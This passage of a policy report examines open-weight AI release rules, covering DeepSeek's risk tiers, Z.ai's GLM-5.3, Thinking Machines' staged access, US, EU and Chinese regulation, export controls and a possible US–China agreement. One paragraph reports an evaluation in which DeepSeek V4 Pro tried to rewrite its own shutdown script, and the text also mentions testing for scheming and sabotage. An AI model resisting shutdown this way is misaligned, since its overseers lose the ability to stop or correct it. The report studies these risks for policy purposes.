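Reactions were divided. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, and OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested that the alarm might exceed the threat, because Kimi K3 had failed at the most serious attacks on browser flaws. But GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and Kimi K3 only 32.2%, so Kimi K3's failure was weak reassurance about GLM-5.3.

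A two-week window could have helped a few partners, but hardly anyone else. Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them high-severity or critical, and it offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Maintainers would still have had to check the reports and write the fixes, and organisations typically take about six weeks to install even an urgent fix. In Commey's baseline example, a two-week window gives defenders only a 9% chance of a head start.

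### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek published a more general rule on 3 December 2026, in a 12-page summary of its policy on severe risks. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation (such as deceiving people on a large scale) and loss of control, when people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. DeepSeek decides separately whether to offer a model through its own service and whether to publish the weights.

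DeepSeek compares the new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed models. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that the company grades each kind of risk separately, so a model with a mediocre overall ranking can still be in the top tier for biology.

| Tier | Capability in that area | Condition for publishing the weights |
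|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Red-line analysis, safeguards, tests without outside filters, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | As for L2, and the analysis must show a safety margin |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable. The safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after the company applies its safeguards. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and doesn't commit to publishing the full analysis. The model's documentation will include a statement of the risks DeepSeek assessed and its reasons for release, but outsiders may not be able to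 tell how wide the margin was.

According to the journalist 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, the L2 conditions require DeepSeek to prefer safeguards that still work after release and to consider releasing the model in stages. Its assessors must also record how much the model adds to existing risk and how much risk has built up in total. Recording the total could help them notice when many small increases add up, although it isn't clear how large a total would stop a release.

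Outside filters can change how a model behaves, and people who download the weights don't get them. In an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with the filters on and 40% with them off, according to ChinaTechNews. DeepSeek paid for the evaluation, but Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings and that the fee did not depend on them.

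DeepSeek's policy doesn't require an outside evaluation of this kind before each release. Its ethics committee, which can refuse a release, has at least seven members from management and from teams including security, law and product. The company may also invite external experts when necessary, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek's options include pausing, switching to another version of the model, or removing the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). It is doubtful that DeepSeek could remove a model's hacking ability, since nobody has shown how to do so without making the model worse at programming.

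GLM-5.3's scores show how much depends on judgement. It beat the closed models at finding flaws but trailed the best of them by more than 20 points at building attacks. If DeepSeek had built a model with the same results in August, it would have belonged in L3 for finding flaws and L2 for building attacks. Both skills count as cyberattack risk, so someone would have had to decide which test mattered more.

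A model can also drop to a lower tier without changing. It moves from L3 to L2 when a closed developer releases something stronger, and from L2 to L1 when a rival publishes stronger weights. Open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months in hacking, so most would never reach L3 for that risk, and one that did might drop out within months. This makes the policy similar to a fixed-gap rule with a gap close to zero. It is an improvement on publishing everything, mainly because of the tests and the power to refuse, but it requires a far smaller gap than the two-year argument does.

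### Thinking Machines' two questions

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company founded by former OpenAI staff, comes closer to explaining why a developer might delay release. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) asks whether the model is safe and whether "the ecosystem" is ready, meaning the organisations and tools that would have to cope with the model's misuse.

Testers judge the model by which harmful tasks it can complete, how easily people can use it, and what happens when someone removes its safeguards. The company judges readiness by looking for several layers of defence. For example, individual organisations should be able to repair their systems early or catch an attack in progress, and researchers should have developed tools that let AI strengthen defences on a large scale.

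The company recognises that defenders learn by working with capable models, but that each expansion of access also reaches more people who might misuse them. It therefore proposes expanding access in stages. A developer might begin with monitored access through its own service, let customers train the model further on the developer's servers, or admit only defenders whose identity it has checked. It would widen access when the evidence supported it, and a model too risky to publish this year might become acceptable later as defences improved. The company also wants the stages to move quickly, since defenders gain little from practising with a model that attackers have already surpassed.

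Thinking Machines tested its open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, for dangerous knowledge and practical skill, general misuse, and responses to harmful prompts in text, images and audio across 17 languages. Four outside organisations got early access. FAR.AI looked for dangerous capabilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Scale AI tested general misuse, and Handshake AI tested how the model treated vulnerable users. Thinking Machines also trained the models further to find out how dangerous someone else could make them.

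In Thinking Machines' own tests, Inkling's results were in line with those of other open-weight models. The company concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk and released the weights.

This decision depended mainly on a comparison with existing open-weight models, and readiness played little part. That is reasonable for a model well behind the frontier, because defenders don't need to prepare for a release that adds nothing to what is already available. But it leaves readiness, the more original half of the framework, largely untested. The company also explains readiness without setting a threshold, so two honest people could look at the same hospitals and software projects and disagree about whether they were ready.

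### What other developers do

Most large developers have published a frontier safety policy, a document that commits them to particular precautions if a model becomes dangerous enough. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes the usual arrangement. The company sets capability thresholds, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon, and tests whether its models are approaching them. If a model gets close, the company protects the weights against theft and adds safeguards to its service.

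This arrangement suits only closed models, because neither measure works once the weights are public. Under the policy, a developer can therefore release the weights only if it shows that the model is still below the threshold.

In the framework it published in February 2025, Meta said it would release a model only if it rated the risk as moderate. It would keep a high-risk model within a small research team until it had reduced the danger, and it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk. Amazon's framework from the same month ruled out deploying a model that exceeded its thresholds without adequate safeguards. Neither framework required a waiting period before release. Amazon's Ergo came out about six months after the first closed model to match it, but this was because Amazon could not build it sooner, not because a rule required the delay.

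OpenAI and Google keep their strongest models closed and publish the weights of weaker ones. This maintains a gap between their open and closed models, but neither company has promised how long that gap will be. Before it published gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model.

The rules of Mistral, the leading European developer of open-weight models, are harder to assess. Mistral came last in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which also gave failing grades to DeepSeek and xAI. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. The index covers safety practices in general, and it came out five months before DeepSeek's policy.

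The table compares the better-documented cases with a two-year rule.

| | What triggers extra caution | Length of delay | Who gets early access | Who checks | Can the developer refuse release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 | Unexpected hacking skill | Two weeks | Security partners and paying customers | Z.ai and its partners | Possible, but it set a date in advance |
| DeepSeek's policy | Matching the best open-weight model in a risk area | No fixed length | Staged release is an option for L2 | Internal committee, sometimes with outside experts | Yes |
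| Thinking Machines | Material added risk, or unready defences | No fixed length | Vetted defenders and users of a monitored service | The company and outside testers | Yes |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | "High" risk after worst-case training | No fixed length | Outside testers | OpenAI, with outside help | Yes |
| Meta's 2025 framework | High or critical risk | Until the risk is moderate | A small research team | Meta | Yes |
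| Two-year rule | Every model | Two years | Users of closed models | Whoever dates the capability | Not after two years |

In every real case, the developer makes the final decision on whether to release its own model. Outside testers can find problems but cannot stop a release.

David Krueger, a machine learning professor, told Canadian legislators that current tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe" (quoted in James Zhang's 2026 paper, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). Zhang adds that developers often don't make clear which attackers they are worried about. A model might help a student with a chemistry degree a great deal but add nothing for a state laboratory. Zhang wants developers to describe the attacker before they test, including technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money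 and available time. This would make results easier to compare and stop a company from choosing the most convenient attacker after seeing the scores.

### Does anyone measure the defenders?

The argument for a two-year delay depends on what defenders do during that time, yet these rules are mostly about the model. DeepSeek's policy counts the help that open weights give defenders as a benefit of release, which is different from checking whether defenders can withstand an attack. Z.ai gave some defenders access but did not make the release depend on what they achieved. Only Thinking Machines asks directly whether defenders are ready.

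Developers and governments could measure some of the progress on defences. For hacking, a developer could track how many of the serious flaws its model had found were fixed, and how many users had installed the fixes. Z.ai had a list of over 1,000 high-severity or critical flaws and could have waited to release the weights until maintainers had fixed, say, 80% of them. For biology, governments could report what share of DNA suppliers screen their orders, or how many essential workers have a good mask. These figures would be incomplete, since defenders can't count the flaws that only attackers know about, but they would still be a better guide to the danger of a release than a comparison with last month's best open-weight model.

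Such a test would also be expensive for the developer, because slow repairs by others would delay its product. In Glasswing, maintainers fixed only a small share of the flaws that Anthropic's model found over several months. A company that promised to wait until 80% of flaws were fixed might wait for years.

### What competition does to a voluntary delay

A short delay need not cost a developer much. Z.ai and Moonshot both sold access to their models before publishing the weights, and until then nobody else could sell the same model more cheaply. A two-year delay would probably cost more, because by then rivals would offer much better models and few people would want the old one.

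*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that the closed developers OpenAI and Anthropic are also under pressure from cheaper open-weight models that customers can run and adapt themselves. Observers have predicted since early 2025 that China's government would force its developers to become more closed, but open-weight releases have continued. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) finds that government support has contributed substantially to China's open-weight development, and that neither this support nor the companies' business strategies are certain to last. Chinese developers might therefore release fewer open-weight models in future for reasons unrelated to safety.

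For now, if only one company delays releasing its weights, it loses customers and protects few people. Suppose five developers can reach a dangerous capability, and each independently has an 80% chance of waiting. The chance that all five wait is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and attackers need only one release. Zhang argues that competition between companies and countries discourages each developer from holding back, and that nobody knows whether safety policies will survive that pressure. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 刘 (2026) also doubts whether DeepSeek's policy will survive, especially where safety conflicts with profit.

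DeepSeek and Thinking Machines have release rules that compare a new model with those already available, so one careless company's release makes it easier for both to approve their next models.

Companies sometimes accept costly delays. 刘 reports that Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to work on its safeguards. But the delay was about two months, far short of two years.

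## What could governments restrict, and would it work across borders?

Governments could try to control who publishes weights, who uses them, or who gets the chips needed to train a model. As of December 2026, neither US nor EU law makes a developer wait two years before publishing weights. A government that imposed such a delay could enforce it only on developers within its jurisdiction, and most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

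### The rules in force

The US government considered restricting open weights in 2024. According to Longterm Wiki, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restrictions and advised the government to monitor the risks instead. That advice was reasonable at the time, when Kapoor and colleagues also thought open weights added little hacking risk. But monitoring helps only if somebody notices a danger before release, because no government can withdraw the weights afterwards.

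The Trump administration favoured openness more strongly. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, opposed export controls on open-weight models and wanted American open-weight models to lead the world, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

US policy on closed models tightened in 2026. Under a June executive order, the government asks companies to share powerful new models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials completed a voluntary framework for these reviews in August. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that it covers only closed American models with the strongest hacking skills, and Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported the exemption for open models in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt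 lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Outsiders can't easily check the details because the White House had not published the framework by mid-October, as Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions*.

Reviewing only closed models could shorten the preparation window. After the government's order of 12 June, Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating the return of its best models. If a review delayed a closed model that long while open-weight developers kept their pace, a four-month window would shrink by about a seventh. Selected partners may get the model during the review, as they did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but small hospitals are unlikely to be selected.

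Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open-weight models would give other countries the lead in developing them. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argues that open models should still undergo risk review. The second position seems right, since a review doesn't have to end in a refusal.

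The European Union's AI Act covers open-weight models. Developers who publish a model under a free licence can skip some of the paperwork, but not if the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Developers who offer such a model in Europe, wherever they are based, have to test it, reduce the serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can order a developer to recall a model, but a recall would not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

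The threshold is a rough guide to danger. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, is 3% below it, but the estimate is too uncertain to show whether the model is above or below the threshold. Developers also need less computing each year to build equally dangerous models, so they can build ones that fall clearly below the threshold.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but set no waiting period before a model's release. Both laws cover open and closed models, but apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, about ten times the estimate for V4 Pro.

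### Testing before release

In the July 2026 statement that Anthropic published, Amodei called for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Testers would look for cyber and biological risks and for signs that a model might act against people's intentions. He would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. He opposes a ban on open-weight models and thinks that tests, not assumptions, should determine whether a particular model is too dangerous.

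According to Axios, Hassabis wants testing to be done by a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private watchdog that Wall Street firms pay for and a government agency oversees. Independent experts would hold most of the seats on its board. At first, developers would voluntarily give the body access to their models up to 30 days before release. Later, every frontier model would have to pass its tests before anyone could deploy it in the US market, including foreign and open-weight models. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown. Amodei prefers an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models.

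The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes letting developers open a model further, in tiers, as the evidence of its safety improves. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to set the risk thresholds and document how to test for them. They point out that companies now reach opposite decisions about similar models. In 2025 Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons, while DeepSeek published an update to R1 that had few restrictions and beat Opus 4 on combined benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so the comparison is imperfect. The institutes also have different priorities. Britain's concentrates on frontier models, while Singapore's seems to focus more on particular applications.

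No US law requires any of this. Such a law would supply the independent testers and the judge that Marks's protocol lacked. But the tests Amodei and Hassabis propose would assess the model, not the state of the defences. To turn them into a readiness test, a government would also have to check how many hospitals had installed the relevant fixes, and withhold the weights if too few had.

R Street Institute's *Model Panic* questions whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily. Making a capability harder to get still delays opportunists, unless they can download a similar model elsewhere. A foreign developer that skipped the American test might lose the right to sell in the United States, but its weights would still be online. Amodei accepts this and says testing would have to be global and include China.

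### Barring companies from Chinese models

In July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, American officials reportedly considered banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. By late September the administration had not decided what to do about open weights, and Hedlin thought the question was getting surprisingly little attention.

Amodei objects that attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. A criminal willing to break into a hospital will also ignore a rule about which model to use. The ban would mostly affect law-abiding companies, including defenders. When Hugging Face investigated its break-in, closed models refused to help, so the company turned to GLM-5.2, which a ban would have made illegal.

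Supporters could reply that a ban would protect companies from hidden faults in Chinese models, or punish Chinese developers for distilling American ones. Hidden faults are a real concern, but testing the models would address it more directly. The punishment might not hurt Chinese developers much, because they earn nothing directly when an American company runs downloaded weights on its own machines. A Z.ai product director, Li Zixuan, said in 2025 that American customers "just don't accept" a Chinese company's paid service, which was one reason to publish the weights.

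### Chips and distillation

Training a frontier model takes a large number of advanced chips, whether or not the developer plans to release the weights. The United States already restricts which chips its companies may sell to China. Amodei wants the US government to stop all sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against smuggling. His main aim is to stop authoritarian governments from gaining a military lead. Slower progress on open-weight models outside the reach of US law would be a side benefit.

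China has a severe shortage of chips. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had 5% of America's computing power, which put it two years behind. Chinese companies also need four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. Yet Chinese open-weight models trail by months, so their developers must be making up most of the difference in some other way.

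Amodei thinks distillation is a large part of how Chinese developers keep up. It takes much less computing than training a model from scratch and can bring them within a few months of the frontier. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) instead stresses better algorithms and model designs, and argues that Chinese laboratories are adapting to the chip shortage.

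If distillation explains most of the catching up, stopping it could push the lag back towards two years without the consent of any Chinese developer. No other proposed measure could do that. But stopping distillation would add little if better algorithms explain most of the catching up, and nobody has published a measurement that separates the two.

Stopping distillation would also be hard. A closed developer can ban accounts that send suspiciously many requests, but a company copying its model can spread requests over many accounts. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the Trump administration considered sanctions against Chinese laboratories accused of distillation. Sanctions need good evidence, and accusations such as the one against GLM-5.2 remain unproven.

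As a side effect, chip controls give Chinese developers another reason to publish their models. Cheung and Wang explain that a country short of hardware gains from letting programmers around the world improve its models. Chinese chipmakers can also adapt their products to a model more easily when they have its weights. Controls could therefore make Chinese models both weaker and more open.

### What export law can reach

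Export law works best on things a government can stop at the border or companies it can punish. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so controls work only at the right chokepoints.

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that the rule did not apply to published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that the Commerce Department thought the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks at the time. The Trump administration withdrew the rule two days before companies had to comply. Cheung and Wang conclude that the US government has no legal tool to control published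 weights.

The US government can still act against one company before publication. The order of 12 June, which led Anthropic to disable two models, was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells a particular company that it needs a licence. The requirement covered every foreign person, including Anthropic's own employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says it is unprecedented to apply export controls to AI models and access to them.

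The letter's legal basis is doubtful. Customers of a closed model receive its answers, while the weights stay on the developer's servers, often in the United States. A Harvard Law Review essay points out that the letter restricted the models themselves rather than particular answers, and that the department has said potential access to technology doesn't count as releasing it. The government would have a simpler case against a company about to publish its weights, because foreigners would then receive them.

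But an order not to publish might violate the constitutional right to free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing system protect speech anyway. American courts faced a similar question over encryption software in the 1990s. In 1999 a panel of appeal judges held that source code could be protected speech, but the court withdrew that opinion before a final ruling. Weights are a harder case because people can learn how a program works by reading its source code, but can't learn how a model works by reading its billions of numbers.

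Requiring licences for open-weight models would also force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloaded one, Just Security observes. That would end open access while doing little about misuse at home.

### Hosting companies and other bottlenecks

Governments can also regulate the companies whose services an attacker needs. Suppliers of synthetic DNA are the clearest example in biology. For other kinds of misuse, Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends paying more attention to companies that provide access to models, and abandoning export controls that don't work.

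Regulating the companies that provide computing power or access to models has some promise, because few people own enough hardware to run the largest open-weight models. Most users have to rent machines or buy access from a hosting company. A government could require those companies to verify their customers and look for signs of attacks, whichever country the model came from.

A rule for hosting companies would give only temporary protection, because models small enough to run at home reach similar capabilities within about a year. It might delay amateur criminals by that long, and nobody would have to persuade a Chinese developer to postpone a release. Criminals could rent machines in countries without such a rule, though the main cloud companies operate across borders and could apply the same checks everywhere. Monitoring would also reduce the privacy that attracts many honest users to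 open weights. The White House framework reportedly applies to the makers of closed models and puts no such duties on hosting companies.

### A delay in one country

Raschka's measurements give a rough idea of what a delay in one country would achieve. The table covers the case where developers elsewhere keep publishing models with their current lags.

| Who imposes a two-year delay | Best open-weight model still free to appear | Lag |
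|---|---|---|
| Nobody | One like Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| The United States | One like Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| China | One like Amazon's Ergo, or a better European model | 175 days or less |
| Both | The best from elsewhere, such as France's Mistral | Not measured |

An American delay would leave attackers with the same models as before. It would also remove the main alternatives to Chinese models, so Just Security expects that shutting down American open-weight development would steer the rest of the world towards China's. A Chinese delay would do more, but it would still lengthen the lag by less than four months.

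A two-year delay by the United States and China would still depend on other countries doing the same. Otherwise, a company in a third country could release a model only one year behind the frontier. It would be the best open-weight model in the world, and could attract users from the American and Chinese developers.

### Countries that depend on open models

Most governments can't afford to train a frontier model, so delaying open releases would hurt them more than it would hurt the United States or China. Singapore's national AI programme built one of its models on Alibaba's Qwen. People had made more than 100,000 modified versions of Qwen by March 2026, and in 2025 Chinese open models overtook American ones in downloads.

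The June order made American closed models look less dependable. The policy expert Saif Khan predicted in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) that much of the world would now prefer Chinese open-weight models, "at least on the margin". A two-year delay would mean asking other countries to rely on closed models for anything that an old open-weight model couldn't do.

Chinese open-weight models may also make the countries that use them dependent on China. An article in Lawfare compares them to the subsidised telephone equipment that Chinese companies sold to developing countries. Ethiopia needed years, and a second Chinese supplier, to regain some bargaining power over its own network. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a country can keep using downloaded weights even if it falls out with the developer. But it would still need chips, data centres and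 newer models, which could tie it to China.

European governments face a similar choice between closed American models and open Chinese ones. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that adopting the Chinese models uncritically would replace one dependency with another. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes a third option, in which middle-sized powers pool their purchasing and build their own systems from open models and varied hardware. A delay would make that option less attractive, since these countries would start two years behind. In return for accepting the delay, they would probably want something such as a guarantee that their hospitals and security teams would not lose access to the best closed models.

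### What China is considering

China's government supports open weights, but it has begun to discuss limits. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping urged countries to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI, according to the Atlantic Council. The same month, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to the think tank CNAS (2026).

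On 16 October the Chinese government proposed adding 40 technologies to its export controls, 23 of them related to AI. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes this as a potential shift in Beijing's long support for open-weight models. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit the export of AI technology for generating or altering malicious code, and restrict the export of technology for finding software flaws. The controls would apply when a company sends restricted technology abroad for someone to run locally, but not when foreigners use a model through a website or programming interface. China Money Network's *China’s Proposal to Restrict Export of AI, Chip, and Solar Technologies* (2026) adds that models with at least 2 trillion parameters could face restrictions. Kimi K3 exceeds that threshold,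 with 2.8 trillion parameters.

It is unclear how much this would affect new open-weight releases. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and that open-source exports would get simplified licences. The licences suggest that some releases would need permission. But a file posted on a Chinese website can be downloaded abroad within minutes, so the government would have to control publication as well as exports. Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 19 days after the draft appeared. Public consultation was due to run until 15 November, and the ministries had not issued the final list as of late October.

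Some Chinese scholars want stricter rules. Cheung and Wang describe a three-tier proposal by Chen Bing of Nankai University. Developers of basic models would only have to register them, frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls, and core technology affecting national security would mostly stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, would forbid publication of any model whose weights could help people make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Huang's rule would probably have blocked the release of GLM-5.3, and unlike a two-year delay, it has no end date. Neither proposal is law, though a commentary account run by China's state broadcaster has explained the idea of tiers to a national audience.

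A senior engineer at Z.ai sees less need for limits, telling Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little because most people lack the hardware to threaten China's security and the United States already has better models. But the engineer underestimates smaller attackers, who can rent the hardware. EconoTimes reports that in Anthropic's tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 completed a full attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview.

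Beijing also has security reasons to keep weights open. A ministry or bank that holds the weights can run a model offline on secret data, and no company can cut it off. Unlike the commercial and diplomatic benefits, these security benefits don't depend on publishing the weights to the world, because the government could give the weights only to approved Chinese organisations.

### What an agreement with China would need

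An agreement to delay releases would need a shared list of dangerous capabilities and a way to decide when the frontier first reached each one. Chinese and American testers could run the same tests on their own countries' models and exchange the results without handing over weights. They would also need to agree on how much effort to put into drawing out a model's capabilities, since a larger budget can change its score as much as months of progress would.

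Cheating would be easy to detect because developers publish weights openly, whereas governments can hide a training run or a weapons laboratory. But detection would come too late, so each government would need the power to stop its own developers before they release a model, and to deal with leaks. China's government could probably get that power quickly. An American administration would first have to settle the constitutional question.

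China would also have to gain something from agreeing. Under a two-year delay, American companies could keep selling the best closed models while Chinese companies gave up their most successful way of reaching foreign users. Beijing might reasonably suspect that the rule was meant to protect America's lead. Washington could offer to relax its chip controls in exchange, but this would weaken the measure that Amodei considers most important and help Chinese developers catch up.

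The United States and China have shown some signs of cooperation. AsiaOne reports that they have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, and that in September they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The dialogue and channel could help them warn each other about a dangerous model, but neither commits anyone to delay a release. When Xi visited Washington that month, Hedlin found that open-weight models were receiving little attention. The Next Web cites Graham Webster's view that China's AI rules are aimed more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic misuse.

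Biology is the most likely subject for an agreement. Amodei thinks limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too, and an engineered disease could spread to China wherever someone released it. Huang's list and DeepSeek's policy both already include biological weapons as a reason to withhold weights. Hacking would be harder to agree on, because the US and Chinese governments hack each other and neither would want to reveal which skills it considers most valuable. An agreement limited to biology would also restrict developers less, because they might be able to filter the dangerous biological knowledge out of a model and publish the rest without waiting.
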